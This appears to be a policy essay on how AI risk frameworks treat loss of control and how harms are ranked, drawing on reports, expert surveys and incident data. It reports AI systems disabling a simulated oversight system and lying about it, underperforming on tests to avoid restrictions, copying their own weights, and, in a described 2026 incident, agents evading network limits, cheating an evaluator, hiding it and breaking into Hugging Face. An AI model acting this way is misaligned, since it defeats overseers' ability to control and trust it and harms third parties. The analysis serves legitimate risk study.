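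When NIST published its list in July 2024, researchers already knew of one way that control could be lost. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the goal of reaching that place, which matched the intended goal only while the coin was there. A far more capable system could make the same kind of error about a goal that matters more.

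Observed instances were scarcer. An early version of a leading chatbot had told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended this, but the chatbot had no means of doing either. Some of the best-known laboratory evidence appeared in December 2024, too late for NIST's list. In one study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Because that instruction invites extreme behaviour, the study is better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

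Nobody has recorded a severe case of loss of control over AI. But NIST can't have required a recorded severe case before listing a risk, because it listed AI's help with biological weapons based on studies that found little such help.

The table shows what a drafter would have done under each meaning, before and after the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

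| If "speculative" means | Decision in July 2024 | Decision in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | Include | Include |
| No observed instance | Probably leave out | Include, if a brief lapse counts |
| No severe instance | Leave out | Leave out |

### The evidence in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. A system would need to combine several abilities, including planning, deception and evading oversight, over long periods and in real conditions. Agents at the time lost track of long tasks and failed to adapt to many unexpected obstacles. They also failed at some steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied what researchers had presented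 as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

The report sets three conditions for a severe case: a system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Experts disagree about all three. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible.

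The evidence for the reassuring part of this judgement was getting weaker. Models had begun to recognise when researchers were testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score could therefore mean either that a model lacked an ability or that it had not used it.

### The Hugging Face incident

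Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to the official summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents were involved and that they entered Hugging Face's systems to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

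The year before the intrusion, Hugging Face had compared loss of control to science fiction. It reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own, according to a timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Scientific American reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a small set of internal data, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether customers' data were affected.

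In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

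Whether the Hugging Face incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents, which meets the UN panel's definition. But people then stopped the agents without great difficulty, so under the Safety Report's definition one can still say that loss of control has never happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers warning levels instead of a yes-or-no answer, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. A list that used such a scale could include loss of control and state that no severe case had occurred.

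### What the UN panel concluded

The panel published its brief on 21 September. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, had set out nearly the same three conditions in February, but for systems that could prevent people from regaining control. OpenAI's agents could break into a company's systems but apparently could not keep people from stopping them, so the incident met the ability condition only in a weaker form.

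The immediate lesson, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were not improving as fast as capabilities. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once agents can understand it and plan around it.

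The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, that governments might adapt, but it made no recommendations. It added that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

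Its press release makes some stronger claims, such as that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident can't establish that, especially if the company had neglected ordinary precautions.

### Poor security or misaligned goals?

Sceptics argue that the agents did nothing surprising. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, points out that OpenAI was running a hacking test, and that systems built for such tests are supposed to get past restrictions and break into servers. Because the test has no human in the loop, OpenAI needed to contain it carefully, and Newport blames the company's sloppiness. The security company Recorded Future reached a similar verdict in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

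Tucker and colleagues object to both the UN panel's choice of case and its interpretation. They argue that calling the breach "misalignment" moves blame from the company to the model, and that existing rules on corporate liability would justify action without appeal to a disputed catastrophe. The panel had already addressed part of this argument. It wrote that civil liability can place some costs on those responsible, but that courts would face hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to pay.

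Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies to the sceptics by addressing why the agents tried to get out at all. It argues that training a model to succeed at tasks gives it goals at several levels. The model will tend to pursue success on the current task, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and seek abilities that help with many tasks. A hacking test explains why the agents were good at breaking into servers, but not why they broke into a company that was not their assigned target. OpenAI came to accept much of this view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

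The two accounts are more similar than either side suggests. Tucker and colleagues write that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces norms weakly, harmful shortcuts become "the logical route". Safety researchers describe much the same process when they say a goal was badly specified. The agents tried to get out because of their training and succeeded because security was poor.

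There is disagreement about how to interpret what the agents wrote. The panel noted that some agents risked getting no reward in order to benefit the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues answer that such text shows only what is plausible given the training data, and should not be taken as evidence of a motive. Their caution is right, but there is cause for concern regardless of what the agents wrote, because the agents broke into another company's systems.

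The more important question is whether ordinary security will still work against more capable agents. Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, think known methods would have prevented the incident, but that controlling future agents is an unsolved research problem. They would put extra money into control before alignment. Control means limits and monitoring that work even if a model is misaligned. They also acknowledge they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

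Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This is reasonable, but nobody can count the incidents that agents hid successfully. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice about global problems, agrees that the incidents caused no significant damage but still thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. These incidents don't settle which of them is right about that risk.

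The category depends on what the drafter thinks caused the incident. If it was only a security failure, NIST's existing entry on information security nearly covers it. If it came from goals the agents acquired in training, stronger security would address only part of the problem, and the risk needs its own entry.

### The state of oversight in December 2026

On 2 December, the UK institute published new evidence on whether monitors can catch an AI agent's undesirable behaviour. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. They consider oversight increasingly critical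 because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

Developers are also relying more on agents. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the institute reported in a late-November letter to the prime minister that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. If each took 200 actions a day and a person needed ten seconds to check each action, checking them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Human review on that scale is impractical, so the monitors' weaknesses matter a great deal.

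These findings weaken the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, which some experts gave as a main reason for considering severe loss of control implausible. The findings don't show that anyone has lost control of an AI system in the Safety Report's sense.

### Whether any framework changed its category

None of the main frameworks appears to have added or moved a category for loss of control between the incident and early December 2026. The EU Code already required companies to assess the risk, so its drafters had the least reason to change it. The next edition of the Safety Report has not yet appeared.

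OpenAI has made more changes outside its framework than to the framework itself. In September it rated Astra Critical, explaining that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating covers this ability but not whether Astra would use it against instructions. Later that month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The document sets out how to investigate and disclose such behaviour, but it does not set a threshold that could delay a release.

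ai-monitor reports that OpenAI also gave the model GPT-6.2 Astra its first High rating for self-improvement, but the category existed before the incident. Constantin linked OpenAI's rewrite of its main framework to the breach, and that rewrite could still give misalignment its own threshold.

NIST has more reason than the others to reconsider, because it promised to add risks to its profile as evidence appeared. Researchers have now studied agents evading control both in laboratories and in a real breach. That should be enough evidence to add an entry for loss of control, by the standard NIST used to include biological weapons in 2024.

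## Disputes over order and emphasis

NIST's generative AI profile lists risks alphabetically, so if NIST added loss of control, it would come eleventh of thirteen, between intellectual property and obscene content. Readers still tend to treat the order of a list as a ranking, and some critics have complained that the wrong harms come first.

Drafters can rank harms by their order on the page, the number of pages each gets, whether an organisation has to assess them, and the duties or resources attached to them. A harm can rank high in one way and low in another, so people who disagree about "emphasis" may be talking about different things.

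### Which rankings change what companies do

The order and length of entries seem to have little effect on their own. A company that signs the EU Code's safety chapter has to assess all four required risks, whatever order they are listed in. The environment had the longest entry in the 2025 Safety Report's risk chapter, yet none of the main developers set a capability threshold for environmental risks, and the next edition dropped the entry.

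Requiring companies to address a harm has more effect than changing its order or emphasis. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion but took up manipulation again because the EU Code requires it. However, OpenAI did not set levels of danger for manipulation, as it had for weapons.

The clearest effects come from duties with consequences. For example, OpenAI postponed a large training run partly because its model Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

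The order in which harms are listed might still matter at a small company with one safety researcher, who could start at the top of the list and run out of time before the end.

### Present harms and possible disasters

CDT Europe raised this worry in December 2024, in its response to the first draft of the EU Code. The draft's list of systemic risks (in the EU sense) had cyberattacks and CBRN weapons at the top and discrimination at the bottom. CDT Europe called this order "backwards". It saw no clear evidence that models added much to what hackers and weapon makers could already do, while researchers had documented bias in models that people were using. It also found loss of control too vaguely defined to know how to test for it. It argued that companies would spend money on these risks at the expense of better-evidenced ones, and that small companies and open-source projects had the least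 money to spare.

CDT Europe asked the drafters either to list the risks from least to most speculative or to state that the order was random. The drafters later took discrimination off the required list, which mattered far more than its place at the bottom of the first draft's list.

CDT Europe agreed that a risk's likelihood and severity should both count, as they do in the AI Act's definition of risk, but objected that the drafters had let severity outweigh likelihood without explaining how. Some of its evidence is now out of date. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, so hacking by AI and a brief loss of control are no longer speculative. CDT Europe's doubts about biological weapons are better supported, because the largest laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave no significant help.

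The usual reply is that some harms are so large and so hard to reverse that even a small chance of them deserves attention. The philosopher Huw Price defends this view in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), partly in answer to a *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The title means that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. Ordering a list by evidence runs into the evidence dilemma again, because every unprecedented disaster would stay near the bottom until it had happened once.

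Severity alone can't determine the order of harms, because anyone can imagine a worse disaster. An argument from severity works only if the disaster has some minimum probability, and people disagree most about how probable it is.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a biased pricing model is certain to overcharge a million people by $200 each next year, a total loss of $200 million. Suppose also a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone uses AI next year to cause a pandemic that kills ten million people. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths.

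Comparing deaths with dollars requires putting a value on preventing a death. US government agencies use figures a little above $10 million. At $10 million each, 1,000 expected deaths count as a loss of $10 billion, which is 50 times the loss from the overcharging, so the pandemic ranks first even though it almost certainly won't happen.

Nobody knows the real probability, however, and the ranking depends on it.

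| Chance of the pandemic next year | Expected deaths | Value at $10 million each | Compared with the $200 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion | 500 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 50 times as large |
| 1 in 500,000 | 20 | $200 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $10 million | One-twentieth as large |

If one expert estimates the probability of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the first would rank the pandemic first and the second would rank the overcharging first. Someone who trusts both equally might average their estimates, which gives about 1 in 2,000. The pandemic would then have an expected harm of $50 billion and rank well above the overcharging. The overcharging would rank first only if the more worried expert had less than about a 1-in-500 chance of being right.

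This is why people who reason from expected harm are rarely moved by the objection that a probability is unknown, and why their critics distrust the method. A drafter can move almost any imagined disaster to the top of a ranking by assuming enough deaths, and no realistic amount of evidence would bring it down. Counting only disasters for which someone can describe a plausible mechanism is a sensible safeguard, but the probability would still be unknown.

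The size of a harm is also an incomplete guide to where effort should go, because some harms are easier to reduce than others. If a test for biased pricing would halve the overcharging, it would save $100 million. If a test for help with weapons would cut the chance of the pandemic by 1% from 1 in 10,000, it would also save an expected $100 million. The two tests would be equally worthwhile, although the expected harm from the pandemic is 50 times as large. CDT Europe's argument would be stronger if it were based on how much harm each effort could prevent, because companies know more about how to reduce bias than about how to prevent loss of control.

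### How often published lists include each harm

Counting how many lists include a harm avoids guessing at probabilities. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) made the largest such count in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched for documents proposing a general classification of AI risks, found 17,288 records, and used software to predict which were worth reading. They checked 91 documents in full and kept 43. By the version published in March 2026, experts' recommendations had raised the total to 74. A December 2025 update added the last nine, which include a British government paper on frontier AI and a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

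The researchers extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted most of them into 24 categories. One person coded each risk and discussed difficult cases with the team. The table shows the categories closest to the five harms.

| Harm | Category in the repository | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Bias | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
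| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 37% |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% |
| Lost jobs | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 49% |

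No single community dominates these lists, since discrimination and weapons get almost equal emphasis. Employment gets much more emphasis here than in the main official documents, probably because a taxonomy doesn't require anyone to act.

The counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries between domains. Slattery and colleagues grouped the 24 categories into seven domains. Misinformation was the least common, appearing in 47% of documents, but they put deliberate disinformation under misuse. If they had put it under misinformation, that domain would have covered at least 51% of documents and would no longer have been clearly last.

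A high count also doesn't show that a harm is important. Researchers who write taxonomies borrow from one another, and Laura Weidinger is the first author of three of the 74 documents. A preprint counts as much as a government report. The search also excluded documents about only one kind of risk, so a detailed study of biological weapons would add nothing to the total for weapons. The researchers acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe each risk was.

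A low count also doesn't mean a risk is unimportant. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from AI agents interacting with each other, but such interactions were part of what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

### What incident records show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records reported harms. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort these reports into the repository's categories, allowing a rough comparison.

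According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker* shows that most recent incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks on individuals, and very few were cyberattacks. The published lists have almost the opposite emphasis, with 60% of documents including cyberattacks and weapons and 37% including fraud. When AI systems themselves failed, the overwhelming majority of incidents involved systems that were unreliable or not capable enough, and very few involved systems pursuing their own goals.

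These records would support CDT Europe's preference for present harms, but they also cover some of those harms poorly. A deepfake of a politician makes news within hours, while biased rejections and jobs that employers never fill rarely come to light, so the database probably undercounts them.

The classification is also uncertain. TIME reported that nobody had fully validated the use of a language model to sort incidents, and that the database combines technologies as different as chatbots and self-driving cars. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some doubt about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable.

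### How experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and could change their ratings after seeing others' reasons. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, then assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

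Without new safeguards, five risks had the highest average severity on a scale of 1 to 5: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their scores ranged from 3.49 to 3.44, so their order means very little. The experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe varied more between risks, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information.

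Practical safeguards lowered every estimate, but the experts still put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for inequality and unemployment, 9% for AI that pursues its own goals, and between 5% and 10% for discrimination. These estimates make it hard to use expert opinion to justify a list of catastrophic risks that includes loss of control but leaves out employment.

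The survey's definition of "catastrophic" explains some of this. A risk qualified if, among other criteria, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, 100 times the financial threshold. Job losses could therefore count as catastrophic with far less total harm than a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts on AI risk may be more worried than other people and less accurate than practised forecasters. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental risk.

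In a separate question, all the experts were asked to choose the three risks that worried them most. Over-reliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked twentieth for severity. The experts may have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure, or they may have worried more about risks outside their own field.

### Does attention to one harm take it from another?

Many objections to the order of a list assume that attention is limited, so that discussing extinction leaves less attention for discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits,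 and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

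This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias. However, the participants could rate every harm highly without having to choose between them. A ministry with ten analysts does have to choose. If it assigns seven to weapons and cyberattacks, it has three left for everything else, however worried all ten are about discrimination. Drafting time is also limited, and a working group that spends its last meeting defining loss of control can't use that meeting to discuss bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

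*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms is largely unsupported in the wider debate, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But interest in all aspects of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, so attention to harms such as bias could have risen and still be lower than it would have been without that discussion.

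Some official decisions fit the distraction claim better. Britain's AI Security Institute and the 2026 Safety Report both dropped bias to focus on other risks. Yet the report also shortened its entry on loss of control, and the institute may have reassigned few staff, since the government said the institute's work would stay the same. In these cases, a focus on severe risks helped lead to the removal of bias, but there is little sign that work on severe risks benefited. To settle the question, researchers would need to track budgets and staff numbers for each harm over several years.

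The trade-off probably depends on the size of the organisation. The EU Code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies, most of which can afford to test for both weapons and discrimination. CDT Europe's concern about limited resources applies more to the small developers that might copy the Code voluntarily.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of the debate over whether to prioritize apocalyptic or present harms adequately describes the harms AI could do in the Global South. It reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords did not want apocalyptic fears to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material. A British list of urgent present harms may therefore omit those that matter most in Kenya.

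### Proposals for joint lists

Several writers reject the choice between present harms and possible disasters. Price wants a coordinated approach to short-term and long-term risks, partly to keep specialists from working inefficiently in isolation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not sharply separate catastrophic harms from others, which would make research on biased hiring tools part of AI safety. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a catastrophe could also build up gradually from many smaller harms. If so, damage to public trust or to democratic institutions could belong on both communities' lists.

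The repository is an example of a joint list. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 version of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and added a seventh domain for failures of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals. They also classified risks by cause, adapting a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warnings about uncontrollable AI.

Showing that both communities endorse the result is harder. The researchers consulted people who had written the included documents, but mainly to find other documents they had missed. Some critics would object to any joint list. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, for example, have argued that people should focus on the real harms of AI instead of "end-of-humanity hype". For them, an entry on loss of control would give credibility to an idea they reject, even if the list also had many entries on discrimination.

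There has been more cooperation on particular documents, such as the rights groups' letter about the EU Code, which The Future Society also signed. Reva Schwartz, who led NIST's 2022 guide to managing bias, and Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who also worked on the repository, helped write the expert survey. But people can use the same list without agreeing on its order. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, and only 26.8% picked it.
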